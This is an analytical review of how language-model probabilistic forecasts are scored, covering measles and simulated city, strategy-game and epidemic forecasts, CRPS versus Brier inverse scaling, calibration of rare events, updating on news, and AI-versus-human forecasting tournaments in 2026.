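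Influenza forecasts have a similar weakness. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that in the second season, a combined forecast from many teams had 86% coverage one week ahead and 78% four weeks ahead, instead of the intended 95%. While hospitalisations rose quickly and then peaked that winter, only one of the forecasts had coverage above 80%, and it relied on human judgment.

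People also forecast too high when growth suddenly stops. In *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, both the human forecasters and a combination of other forecasts missed the July 2021 peak and predicted far too many cases for the next three weeks. Their 90% ranges for cases contained only 62% to 69% of outcomes over the whole study. People and language models therefore both make the mistake of expecting growth to continue, although these studies can't show whether language models do it more than people do.

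A forecast can overshoot a peak without being badly calibrated if its range is wide enough. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* reports that the forecasts tended to predict much larger peaks than occurred, but in the examples from early 2022 the actual peaks fell inside the four-week ranges.

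## Why two scoring rules give opposite verdicts on the same forecasts

More capable models' long-range measles forecasts scored worse on the CRPS but better on the Brier score. The CRPS depends on how far a forecast overshoots, while the Brier score depends only on the stated probability of crossing one threshold. Neither score measures calibration alone, but the more capable models did better on a direct check of coverage.

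### One set of forecasts, two scores

Merrill and colleagues calculated Brier scores by converting each model's five quantiles into probabilities that the weekly count would exceed each of nine thresholds. The thresholds ranged from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the actual outcomes. The table shows how each score correlates with capability.

| Score | 16 weeks ahead | 20 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
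| CRPS | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Brier score, range over nine thresholds | +0.28 to +0.55 | +0.28 to +0.57 |

At 16 weeks, the Brier correlation is weakest at the lowest threshold, peaks at the sixth and is still +0.43 at the ninth. It is distinguishable from zero at the six highest thresholds.

The same reversal appeared in a strategy game, where the models forecast each civilisation's treasury, territory, population and number of cities. The correlation was −0.51 with the CRPS and +0.50 with a Brier score. The researchers calculated the Brier score from the same answers as the CRPS, so the reversal can't come from models finding yes-or-no questions easier than ranges.

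The two results are compatible because the CRPS adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold, not just nine. Suppose a state records 300 cases, and a model's p75 was 400 and its p90 was 1 million. The model gave a 25% chance of more than 500 cases, for a Brier score of about 0.06, and a 17.5% chance of more than 500,000, for a score of about 0.03. Both scores are low, and no Brier score can exceed 1. But the CRPS includes scores like these for every threshold between 400 and 1 million, which total about 32,000.

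If more capable models do better at each of the nine thresholds tested but worse when all thresholds are combined, they most likely do worse at thresholds outside the tested range, far above nearly all actual outcomes. Merrill and colleagues are therefore only partly right to conclude that the reversal comes from using one threshold instead of all of them, and not from which threshold they chose.

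The paper recommends that evaluators report the CRPS, the log score, or Brier scores at several high thresholds. But in the measles test, Brier scores at thresholds up to the 90th percentile of outcomes didn't reveal a problem. To find one with Brier scores, an evaluator would probably need thresholds higher than almost any count that occurred.

The log score might miss the problem too. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) points out that it depends only on the probability, or probability density, that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The score is the logarithm of that value. In the example above, the outcome of 300 is below the p75, so lowering the p90 from 1 million to 1,000 would leave the log score unchanged. The CRPS can penalize an upper tail that extends much too far far more heavily than the log score does, although it has a reputation as the more lenient of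 the two. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) explains that the CRPS penalty stays finite even when a forecast gives the actual outcome no chance.

### Most of the forecasts were too low

The models' average coverage 16 weeks ahead shows that overshooting was not their usual error. The p50 and p90 figures come from Merrill and colleagues, and the p75 figure comes from the later reanalysis by Lee and colleagues.

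| Quantile | Outcomes that should fall below it | Outcomes that did |
|---|---|---|
| p50 | 50% | 10% |
| p75 | 75% | 15% |
| p90 | 90% | 21% |

Part of this shortfall may come from the researchers' choice of starting points before the peak. Still, all 28 models had the error at 20 weeks, with more than the expected 25% of outcomes above their p75.

More capable models came closer to having 90% of outcomes fall below their p90, with a correlation of +0.54 between capability and the share of outcomes below it. They also gave wider ranges. The correlation between capability and the distance from p10 to p90, relative to the season's peak, was +0.45. The widening was clearest above the median. Below the median, the correlation between capability and width was +0.32, which is not distinguishable from zero.

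More capable models were better calibrated at the 90th percentile but had worse CRPS scores. Merrill and colleagues report both results, but they also write that the most capable models are the most likely to miscalibrate the upper tail when growth reverses. Coverage in the measles forecasts doesn't support that claim if calibration is meant strictly.

The coverage figures also make it harder to accept the paper's explanation that a higher p90 helped in severe seasons and hurt in the more common routine ones. Outcomes were above the p90 in about 79% of forecasts, and a somewhat higher p90 would have improved the score in all of them. For the average model, the p90 was therefore above the outcome in only about 21% of forecasts, and these could outweigh the rest only if the overshoots were very large.

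Overshoots can be that large because case counts cannot fall below zero but have no practical upper limit in these forecasts. A forecast that is too low can therefore never have a CRPS greater than the outcome itself. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) shows that exponential growth adds to this imbalance. After 16 weeks, a forecast with a continuous weekly growth rate 0.1 too low is 80% below the outcome, while one with a rate 0.1 too high is almost 400% above it.

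### How one forecast can decide the average

Suppose two models each forecast ten outcomes, and every outcome turns out to be 300 cases. Model A always gives a p90 of 200. Model B gives a p90 of 400 nine times and 1,000,000 once.

- Each of A's forecasts is 100 too low, for a pinball loss of 0.9 × 100 = 90.
- Nine of B's forecasts are 100 too high, for a loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10 each.
- B's remaining forecast is 999,700 too high, for a loss of 99,970.

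| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes below the p90 (target 90%) | 0% | 100% |
| Average loss | 90 | 10,006 |
| Median loss | 90 | 10 |

B has much better coverage and the lower loss on nine of the ten forecasts, but its average loss is over 100 times as high. Even a much smaller overshoot would give B the worse average, as long as its one bad p90 exceeded 8,400.

A few extreme forecasts may also explain the measles averages of the five models that scored above 100,000 cases at 20 weeks. About 1,250 series had an outcome at that horizon, so a single forecast with a p90 of around 4 billion and otherwise sensible quantiles would produce such an average. Merrill and colleagues don't say how many forecasts were responsible. Their main plot of the measles results leaves out these five models, but the correlation of −0.41 includes them.

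The correlation uses only ranks, so a model with an extreme average score affects it no more than any other last-place model would. But a single forecast can be enough to put a model in last place.

Other evaluations have had the same problem. Bosse and colleagues compared seven forecasting models in 32 European locations during the COVID-19 pandemic. Fewer than 0.2% of each model's forecasts were wildly wrong, but these had too much influence on the averages. The researchers removed these forecasts to show how different scores behave, but advised that evaluations should normally keep them.

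Lee and colleagues found a more extreme case when they tested prompts for a simulated city. Three bad replies out of 10,800 raised the average score for one version of the prompt from 0.065 to 216. In those replies, the models used the wrong units for traffic or repeated population figures as answers to other questions. Such replies are serious faults in a forecasting system, but they reveal little about how a model judges uncertainty. The average score doesn't show whether a high value comes from such mistakes or from a model's real belief that an epidemic will keep growing.

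### Whether the largest errors should count most

Merrill and colleagues defend the CRPS by arguing that evaluations of epidemic and financial forecasts have to include the tails, because extreme outcomes determine whether a hospital is overwhelmed or a portfolio faces a margin call.

This is a good argument when losses grow in proportion to the error. If a health agency's software orders supplies for the p90 without anyone checking, an overshoot of a million cases costs about a thousand times as much as one of a thousand. An average score should reflect that difference, and good forecasts for other states don't undo the damage.

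This argument is weaker when people read the forecasts before acting. No official would plan for a million measles cases a week in one state, but a p90 of 200 looks reasonable and could leave a hospital unprepared for 300. The harms that Merrill and colleagues mention, such as overwhelmed hospitals and margin calls, also come mainly from underestimating an extreme outcome. In the measles data, more capable models made that error less often. A critic can therefore accept that tails matter and still object that a few series may have determined the ranking.

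Both positions are consistent with the same numbers. The negative correlation is evidence about the expected loss from acting on every forecast exactly as stated, not about whether a typical forecast from a more capable model is worse.

### Scores that limit the effect of size

Several alternatives to the plain average could show how much the measles result depends on a few large errors, but each obscures other information.

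#### Dividing by a typical size

The simplest approach is to divide scores by a measure of scale, so that large states don't count more than small ones. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) describes dividing a model's CRPS by the average error of a benchmark forecast. The result shows whether the model beats the benchmark, but not how many cases it missed by. These ratios are generally not proper scores, although Bosse and colleagues consider them largely unproblematic in practice.

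Dividing each error by the eventual outcome is a more serious mistake, because it rewards forecasts that are too low. Suppose 100 and 1,000 cases are equally likely and the forecaster has to name one number. Under absolute error, both forecasts score the same on average. After dividing by the outcome, the average penalty is 0.45 for naming 100 and 4.5 for naming 1,000.

Normalisation doesn't necessarily remove the effect of overshoots. Lee and colleagues divided their city scores by fixed scales, yet three replies still pushed the average to 216. In the strategy game, Merrill and colleagues still found a correlation of −0.49 using a normalised CRPS, so the inverse scaling there was not only due to some quantities being larger than others.

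#### Scoring logarithms

Bosse and colleagues propose taking the logarithm of both the forecast and the outcome before calculating the CRPS. The score then measures relative error, so a forecast of 600 for an outcome of 300 scores the same as a forecast of 60,000 for an outcome of 30,000. For an epidemic, it also measures how well the forecaster judged the growth rate. Taking the logarithm after calculating the CRPS instead makes the score improper. In one simulation, a forecaster scored best under that method by stating a spread of 0.9 when the true value was 1.

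In the ten-outcome example, pinball loss on the log scale averages 0.36 for model A and 0.11 for model B, so B now scores better. Bosse and colleagues saw a similar effect in the European data. On the log scale, missing a peak mattered less, and failing to predict a new rise from low numbers mattered more. One model that often overshot moved up the ranking.

Log scores don't reflect the absolute number of cases, which determines how many hospital beds are needed. They are also unreliable when counts are near zero. Evaluators usually add 1 to every count because zero has no logarithm, but a forecast range that includes zero can still look extremely wide. If they add a much smaller number, such as 0.001, the smallest countries can get the most weight.

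Merrill and colleagues haven't published log-scale scores for measles, but the inverse scaling would probably weaken on that scale and might reverse. Taking logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes before scoring is equivalent to weighting each threshold x by 1/x in the CRPS, which greatly reduces the influence of thresholds in the millions. More capable models had better Brier scores at all nine thresholds in the usual range of outcomes, which would carry relatively more weight. Other weightings can emphasise extreme outcomes instead.

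#### Scaling by the forecast's own spread

Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, offer a different solution, the scaled CRPS. They were concerned that an average CRPS depends mostly on the cases with the greatest uncertainty, so a model can win by doing well on those and badly on the rest. With the sign reversed so that lower is better, their score is

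scaled CRPS = E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ log E|X − X′|

Here X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast and y is the outcome. The first term is the average distance from the forecast to the outcome, divided by the forecast's spread. The second term penalizes a wide spread, but grows only with the logarithm of the spread. The score remains proper.

The table compares three forecasts for an outcome of 300 cases. Each forecast gives two values a 50% chance each.

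| Forecast | CRPS | CRPS of logarithms | Scaled CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 or 110 | 195 | 1.05 | 21.2 |
| 100 or 500 | 100 | 0.40 | 3.6 |
| 100 or 1,000,000 | 249,975 | 2.30 | 7.6 |

All three scores rank the second forecast best, but they differ on the other two. By the CRPS, the forecast that includes a million cases is more than a thousand times worse than the narrow one. On the log scale, it is about twice as bad. By the scaled CRPS, it is better than the narrow one because its wide spread already allows for a large error.

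The scaled CRPS would therefore favour wide ranges over narrow ones that are too low, which may benefit the more capable models in the measles test. But it obscures how unhelpful a very wide range can be. Bolin and Wallin also warn that treating every scale equally is not always desirable. If each county's disease forecast counts the same, a person in a small county has more influence on the result than a person in a large one.

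#### Taking the median

A few absurd forecasts can't change a median score much, but the median can stay low even when errors are enormous in up to half the series. In the epidemic experiment with Llama 3.1, post-training raised the smaller model's median CRPS at 90 days only from 270 to 310, while the mean rose from 15,000 to 400 million.

Medians also reward forecasters for ignoring unlikely events. Someone who never allows for a crash that happens 10% of the time can still have an excellent median score. Counting the series on which the error grew at least tenfold, as Merrill and colleagues did for Llama, avoids much of this problem. One absurd forecast adds only one to the count, but frequent large errors still raise it a lot.

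## Simulated worlds in which the true probabilities are known

A real measles season happens only once, so nobody can find out what chance a forecaster should have given to a severe one. ForecastBench-Sim avoids this problem by using simulated worlds that researchers can replay. In its first version, more capable models made worse long-range forecasts of quantities in a strategy game, but in its latest version they made better ones.

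### How replays reveal the true probability

Lee and colleagues used three simulators in the November 2026 version:

- Micropolis is the open-source release of the city-building game SimCity. Fifteen cities run without a mayor while floods, earthquakes and other disasters strike, and the questions look up to ten game years ahead.
- FreeCiv is a strategy game in which five computer-controlled civilisations compete. The researchers paused eight games at turn 60 and asked about later turns, up to turn 210.
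- Starsim simulates how a disease spreads from person to person, and produced the four outbreaks discussed earlier.

The procedure is similar in all three:

1. The researchers run the simulator to a chosen point and save its complete state.
2. A program writes a report on that state, with current figures and their history.
3. The language model reads the report and gives a probability for each event or five quantiles for each quantity.
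4. The simulator restarts from the saved state 1,000 times, each time with a new random seed, which changes only the chance events.

If a flood hits the city in 230 of the 1,000 replays, its true probability q is about 23%. The standard error of such an estimate is at most 1.6 percentage points.

A forecast f has a Brier score of (1 − f)² in the replays where the event happens and f² in the others, so its average score is

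q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term is the score of the true probability. Subtracting it leaves the excess Brier score, (f − q)². For quantities, the excess score is the average CRPS over the replays minus the score of the replays' own quantiles.

Squared errors hardly distinguish between forecasts of rare events. If the true probability is 4%, forecasts of 0.1% and 8% have nearly the same excess Brier score, about 0.0015 and 0.0016, although the first makes the event seem 40 times too rare. Lee and colleagues therefore score rare events in bits:

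excess bits = q × log₂(q / f) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q) / (1 − f))

The forecast of 0.1% now scores 0.158 and the forecast of 8% scores 0.019.

A model may be unable to achieve an excess of zero, because the replays start from the complete saved state and the model is given only a report. The FreeCiv report, for example, contains no map. Even the best possible forecast from the report can therefore differ from the true probability.

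### Capability and simple baselines

All three simulations tested the same 24 models. The table shows how their scores correlate with the ECI (positive if more capable models forecast better). The baseline for an event is the average true probability of the same question in the other worlds of the same simulator, and the baseline for a quantity is its current value plus the changes seen in those worlds.

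| Task | Correlation with ECI | Models that beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| City, events with a 5–95% chance | +0.80 | 17 of 24 |
| City, rare events | +0.75 | 16 of 24 |
| City, quantities | +0.82 | 11 of 24 |
| Strategy game, events with a 5–95% chance | +0.18 | 0 of 24 |
| Strategy game, rare events | +0.34 | 9 of 24 |
| Strategy game, quantities | +0.59 | 0 of 24 |
| Strategy game, events after one revealed fact | +0.38 | 0 of 24 |
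| Epidemic without vaccination | +0.75 | 19 of 24 |
| Epidemic with vaccination | +0.67 | 23 of 23 |

A score that combines all nine tasks has a correlation of +0.86 with capability (95% interval 0.69 to 0.93). But even the best model did worse than the baseline on quantities in the strategy game, with an excess score of 0.402 compared with 0.070.

The baseline has an advantage there, because it uses the results of other games, while the models had only a report on the first 60 turns. People also found the game difficult to forecast. In a pilot that Lee and colleagues described in June 2026, ten participants forecast 24 quantities, and their combined forecast did no better than spreading the probability evenly over the five answer ranges. The models' errors probably didn't come from misreading the report, because nine models made almost no mistakes when the researchers asked them for figures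 it contained.

### Opposite correlations in the same strategy game

In May 2026, Merrill and colleagues reported a correlation of −0.42 between capability and CRPS performance at the longest horizon in FreeCiv (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02). In November, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of +0.59, and the correlation was positive at every horizon. Both teams paused the games at turn 60 and asked for five quantiles, but the studies differed in many other ways.

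| | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 28, with an ECI of 114 to 155 | 24, with an ECI of 131 to 162 |
| Reasoning | Each model's default | Lowest setting where adjustable |
| Games | 11 | 8 |
| Questions on quantities | About 330 per horizon | 60 per horizon |
| Quantities | Treasury, territory, population, cities, technologies and overall score | The same without treasury, plus counts of events such as captured cities and completed wonders |
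| Longest horizon | Turn 270 | Turn 210 |
| Outermost quantiles | p10 and p90 | p5 and p95 |
| Ground truth | One continuation of each game | 1,000 replays of each game |
| Normalisation | Apparently none for the −0.42 | Scores divided by a typical range of outcomes for each kind of question |

The shorter horizon can't explain the change of sign on its own, because the May correlation was already −0.36 at turn 210. Subtracting the true distribution's score can't explain it either, because this changes every model's score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged.

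The correlation's positive sign doesn't seem to depend on models released since May. Nine models appear in both panels, and their published November scores give a correlation of +0.53, though nine is a small sample. The November team also put up to 20 questions on quantities into one prompt, but an earlier run with one question per prompt gave almost the same correlation, +0.61.

The lower reasoning settings in November could also have weakened the inverse scaling, but this is less certain. In May, the inverse scaling was stronger among the 11 models that reasoned before answering (−0.56), which supports this explanation. However, the correlation was also negative among six models that could reason but did not (−0.79, p = 0.06).

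Replacing one continuation with 1,000 replays could matter more. A single war can change many outcomes in a game, and that one chance event then affects every model's score. With only 11 games, chance could favour models that forecast high or models that forecast low. The interval around −0.42 again reflects only the choice of models, so it doesn't account for this kind of chance.

#### The missing treasury questions

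The choice of quantities is the most promising explanation. Here are the May correlations at the longest horizon for each one:

| Quantity | Correlation with ECI |
|---|---|
| Treasury | −0.46 |
| Territory | −0.36 |
| Population | −0.12 |
| Cities | −0.10 |
| Overall score | +0.12 |
| Technologies | +0.22 |

Only the treasury correlation is distinguishable from zero, and the November questions on quantities leave treasury out. Only 51 of the 300 questions are about technology counts, but they account for about half of the total normalised CRPS, before subtracting the score of the true distribution. A civilisation's technology count never falls in this game, so its growth cannot be followed by a collapse.

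Of the simulated quantities, treasury most resembles a boom and bust. It fell by more than 40% from its peak in 91% of the worlds in the May study. Lee and colleagues reported in June that the models' treasury forecasts at the two longest horizons were far too high, with about half of the outcomes below the models' p10, where only 10% should be. By contrast, most of the quantities in the November version grow strongly after turn 60.

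The same tendency could therefore explain both results. In the May data, more capable models gave higher upper quantiles, which improves scores when growth continues and worsens them when it stops. If these models also gave higher upper quantiles in November, that would have improved their scores on questions about growing quantities.

But this account doesn't explain all the results. Merrill and colleagues removed treasury from the four quantities that often decline, leaving territory, population and city counts, all of which are also in the November version. The correlation at turn 270 then weakened to −0.26 and was no longer distinguishable from zero, but at turn 240 it was still −0.42 (p = 0.03). Normalisation doesn't resolve the conflict either, because the inverse scaling in May also appeared in normalised scores.

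In the section on real-world relevance, Lee and colleagues discuss the models' low upper quantiles, which appear in both versions, but not the change of sign. So it is unclear how much of the reversal comes from the questions and how much from the small number of games. The most direct test would be to ask the November models about treasury at turns 210 to 270 and score their answers against 1,000 replays. If the correlation turned negative again, the inverse scaling would be real but specific to quantities that collapse. If it stayed positive, chance in the 11 original games would become a more likely explanation.

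### Why rare events seem to be overestimated

In the city simulator, 940 questions were about events with a true probability above zero and no higher than 5%, such as a nuclear meltdown in some of the cities. The true probabilities averaged 1.5%, but every model's average forecast was higher, ranging from 5% to 30%. More capable models tended to overestimate less (the correlation between capability and average forecast was −0.68).

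Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would seem to exaggerate rare dangers if questions were chosen by their true probability, so this result does not by itself show that language models exaggerate them. Suppose ten cities have identical reports. The chance of a meltdown is 1% in nine of them and 41% in the tenth, because of something the report leaves out. The average is 5%, so the best forecast from the report is 5% for every city, and that forecast is calibrated. If we keep only the cities where the true probability is 5% or less, the tenth city drops out, and the forecast is five times the true probability in the nine that remain.

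Random errors have the same effect. A forecast for an event with a true probability of 1% can be too low by at most 1 percentage point but too high by up to 99. The forecasts of any forecaster with imperfect information will therefore tend to look too high for rare events and too low for near-certain ones.

This effect was large in the strategy game. The baseline there is an average of true probabilities from other games, so it has no tendency to exaggerate danger, but it gave the rare events an average probability of 17% when their true average was 2%. The language models gave them an average of 21%. On 50 events with an average true probability of 98%, every model scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

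Both errors arise largely because the forecasts change little as the true probability changes. Among events with a true probability of 5–95%, the average forecast rose only from 26% for the least likely group to 38% for the most likely, while the average true probability rose from 9% to 91%. This may also explain why more capable models overestimate rare events less in the city simulator. They are better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, so they give the unlikely ones lower forecasts.

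A model can also score well on rare events because it tends to give low probabilities. The nine models that beat the baseline on rare events in the strategy game were the ones with the lowest forecasts overall. This tendency hurt their scores on more likely events, and the models' rankings on the two sets of questions are strongly negatively correlated (−0.70).

Choosing questions by their true probability can even penalise the best possible forecast. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a report that contains no useful information, so that the best forecast is the average true probability, m. If the researchers then pick questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1,

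expected excess Brier score of forecasting m = 1/12 + (m − ½)²

A constant forecast of 50% scores 1/12, or about 0.083. With m = 20%, the better-informed forecaster does worse, scoring 0.173. This is one reason not to read much into every model's loss to a constant 50% on the strategy game's 5–95% questions, which the researchers had spread evenly in this way.

#### The effect of the prompt

The size of the overestimate also depends on how many questions share a prompt. Lee and colleagues asked eight models about five cities in several formats. The models' forecasts for rare events were too high by an average of 15 percentage points with one question per prompt and 7 points with 50. The questions were the same, so their selection can't explain the difference.

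Some models seem to have copied numbers from the instructions, which gave 0.65 and 0.03 as sample answers. GPT-5 Mini answered exactly 0.65 to about a quarter of the questions when each prompt contained one question, but to only 2% when each contained two. Leaving out the answers of 0.65 reduced the average loss on rare events in single-question prompts from 0.241 to 0.208 bits, which is still about twice the loss with 50 questions per prompt.

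In the strategy game, grouping questions generally lowered the forecast probabilities, which improved scores on rare events and worsened scores on likelier ones. The two runs also differed in other ways, such as their dates.

Finding out whether the models really exaggerate rare events would require a calibration check, which groups the questions by forecast instead of by true probability. The check must include every question, even the 826 in the city simulator about events that didn't happen in any of the 1,000 replays.

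### Upper quantiles that are too low

For quantities in the strategy game, the models made the opposite error. At 150 turns ahead, 55.8% of outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile, averaged over the 24 models, when only 25% should have. Selection by true probability is not a plausible cause this time, because Lee and colleagues drew these questions at random from nearly all the candidates. They excluded only 40 of the 1,502 candidates, because the outcomes for those 40 had a median of zero or too little spread.

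They also compared this result with the measles forecasts from Merrill and colleagues. At 20 weeks ahead, 82.3% of outcomes exceeded the forecast 75th percentile, and the average error was in the same direction at every horizon in both settings.

| Forecasts | Horizon | Outcomes that should exceed p75 | Outcomes that did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy game, 24 models | 150 turns | 25% | 55.8% |
| Measles, 28 models | 20 weeks | 25% | 82.3% |

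Lee and colleagues present this as evidence that the simulator can reveal failures that also occur with real data. The match is encouraging, but in both tasks a forecaster who assumes that recent conditions will continue will forecast too low. The measles histories end before the seasonal peak. The strategy games pause at turn 60, when hardly any cities have been captured or wonders completed, and most quantities grow strongly afterward.

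The error doesn't always go in this direction, since many of the Treasury forecasts were too high. A more general description would be that the ranges don't allow enough for changes in conditions. In the November version, the models' 5th to 95th percentile ranges contained 22% to 77% of outcomes, depending on the model, when they should have contained 90%. Some of these ranges may have been wide enough but in the wrong place.

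This resembles a failure that depends on the regime, but it isn't a direct test of one, because the main results group questions by horizon and true probability, not by whether the world was calm or in turmoil when the simulation paused. The design would allow that comparison. For example, one could sort the strategy games by whether a major war was under way at turn 60, which is known before any of the outcomes.

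### Updating on news of a change

Models could still be useful in a crisis if they adjusted their probabilities well once told about it. Lee and colleagues tested this with 400 question-fact pairs from the strategy game. The model first gave a probability for an event. It was then told one true fact about turns 61 to 90, such as the outbreak of a war or the loss of three cities, and answered again. The correct revised probability is the share of replays with that fact in which the event happened.

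Among the 185 pairs in which the true probability shifted by more than 5 percentage points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But the updates were poorly sized, and on average the second forecast was no better than the first (a change of −0.002 in the excess Brier score, where a positive number would be an improvement).

An update in the right direction can make a forecast worse if it is too large. Suppose a model correctly gives an event a 40% probability, and a new fact then raises the true probability to 45%. If the model moves to 60%, it is off by 15 points, rather than the 5 it would have been off by staying at 40%, and its excess Brier score is 0.0225 rather than 0.0025. When the first forecast is correct, an update helps only if it is less than twice the true shift.

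The average update was 17 points, compared with an average true shift of 7. The models weren't inflating every shift by the same factor, since their average update rose about one for one with the true shift. But individual updates varied widely around that trend, even when the fact hardly changed the true probability.

Updating hurt accuracy most when the fact and the question concerned the same quantity, for example when a model learned that a civilisation had lost three cities and then forecast its number of cities much later. These updates worsened the excess Brier score by 0.053 on average and made 23 of the 24 models less accurate. The models may have expected an early loss to last, although a civilisation can recover over 100 turns. On the other pairs of facts and questions, updating improved the score slightly, by 0.006.

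Most of the error was already present before the update. Forecasts made after the new fact was revealed had an average excess Brier score of 0.119. A forecaster who knew the true probability before the fact was revealed, and then ignored the fact, would have scored 0.015. For most of these questions, improving the first forecast would have helped far more than improving the update.

### Forecasting the effect of a vaccine

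The epidemic questions test how models respond to a planned change. Lee and colleagues added a sentence to the report saying that 25%, 50% or 90% of the population would receive a vaccine on day 21. The vaccine cuts the chance of infection at each exposure by 95%. Researchers can't observe how a real epidemic would have gone with a different vaccination campaign, but the simulator can replay the same outbreak with each campaign.

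In the slowest of the four outbreaks, the median number of new infections by day 40 was as follows:

| Share vaccinated | New infections, days 21 to 40 |
|---|---|
| None | 1,669 |
| 25% | 863 |
| 50% | 388 |
| 90% | 55 |

All 23 models with complete answers beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. For 22 of them, the forecast with the vaccine was also more accurate than reusing the model's own forecast without it, a comparison that better isolates the response to the vaccine. So nearly all the models made useful adjustments for an intervention that would break the existing trend.

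More capable models did better overall (correlation +0.67, 95% interval 0.34 to 0.85). The correlation was +0.70 when a quarter of the population received the vaccine, +0.48 when half did and +0.25 when 90% did. The last figure is not distinguishable from zero, perhaps because so few infections remained that large errors were less likely.

Earlier pilots in the strategy game gave mixed results. In June, Lee and colleagues described two changes to a civilisation, a switch to a republic and a gift of 500 gold. Across nine models, forecasts were closer to the outcome on average when the models knew about the change. But in a separate check of the switch to a republic with Claude Opus 4.5, the Brier score worsened from 0.169 to 0.360.

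Models that adjust their forecasts well may still forecast poorly. Only seven of the 24 models beat the SIR equations on the questions without a vaccine, and Lee and colleagues did not repeat that comparison for the vaccination questions. The equations' results were within 2% to 12% of the true median. The researchers used the same result for all five quantiles, so the other 17 models scored worse than a forecast that stated no uncertainty.

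## What forecasting tournaments and prediction markets show

In 2026, AI systems caught up with some of the best human forecasters at predicting real events. The tournaments that showed this mix many subjects and last a few months each, so they are weak evidence of how the systems would do in a crisis. Studies of prediction-market questions report calibration or scores by subject, but some subjects have fewer than ten questions.

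### How AI systems compare with the best human forecasters

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments for bots that use language models to research and answer questions about future events. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. Nobody knew the outcomes yet, so the models could not have memorized them, unlike in the tests on COVID-19 and house prices.

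Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and those of ten leading bots into another. It chose the bots by their results on questions that the professionals did not answer. For a yes-or-no question,

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(b / h)

where b and h are the probabilities that the bot team and the human team gave to what actually happened. A negative score means that the professionals did better.

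| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval or p-value |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | p = 0.935 |

If the professionals gave an outcome 50%, a score of −20.03 means the bots gave it about 41%, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 49.9%. Metaculus found the professionals clearly ahead in the second quarter of 2025 (p = 0.00001). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports no significant gap between the two groups, and no significant change since spring (p = 0.784).

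The close result was for a team of selected bots. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08. Among individuals, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup, in August. De Neufville, who works with one of the competing AI companies, considers these contests less rigorous than a direct comparison.

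Results on ForecastBench, another benchmark, are similar. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. A test of equal accuracy between the superforecasters and the top system, from the company Cassi AI, gave p = 0.41. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets.

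The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, and the institute adjusts statistically for the difference in questions. It warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to their usual method. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is reasonable. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026, along with questions that call for quantiles.

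Both the humans and the AI systems could see a recent market price for each market question. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how much that price helped forecasters. ForecastBench reports scores as 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50.

| Forecaster on market questions | Score |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
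| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Submitting the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price available to them, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The baseline models' forecasts added little information about these events beyond what the price already reflected, although, as Dominus points out, a forecast close to the market price does not prove that a system copied it. If other systems depend on the price as much, they will repeat the market's mistakes in a crisis.

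### Why a good season says little about a crisis

Metaculus's spring analysis compares the two teams by question type, but not by subject, time horizon or the conditions when a question opened.

| Question type | April–June 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | −14.8 | −2.5 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.0 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.5 |

The bots led on numeric questions, even though language models gave very poor ranges in the epidemic and strategy-game tests. But this lead comes from fewer than 30 questions, and Metaculus's rules exclude the worst errors. Each numeric question has a lower and an upper bound, and the software rejects forecasts that put almost no probability between them, so it would probably reject a forecast of a million measles cases before scoring it.

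About 56% of the spring questions were yes-or-no, and many of those asked whether something would cross a threshold. As with the measles forecasts, such questions can't show how far a forecast would overshoot the actual value.

Comparing bots with people also hides any error they share. If the true risk of a market crash is 40% and both teams give it 5%, their head-to-head score is zero whether or not the crash happens.

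The overall average could hide even a large difference between the teams on questions about unusual conditions. If the bots had trailed by 20 points on ten such questions and led by 0.86 points on the other 89, their spring score would still have been −1.25. A separate average for those ten questions would be imprecise. The spring results imply a standard deviation of about 18 points per question, so the margin of error for a ten-question average would be about 13 points either way.

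The questions in a season are also not fully independent. One banking crisis could decide 50 questions about interest rates, share prices and company failures, but together they would show how well a model forecasts in only one crisis. Metaculus gives some related questions in the bot tournament less weight to limit this problem.

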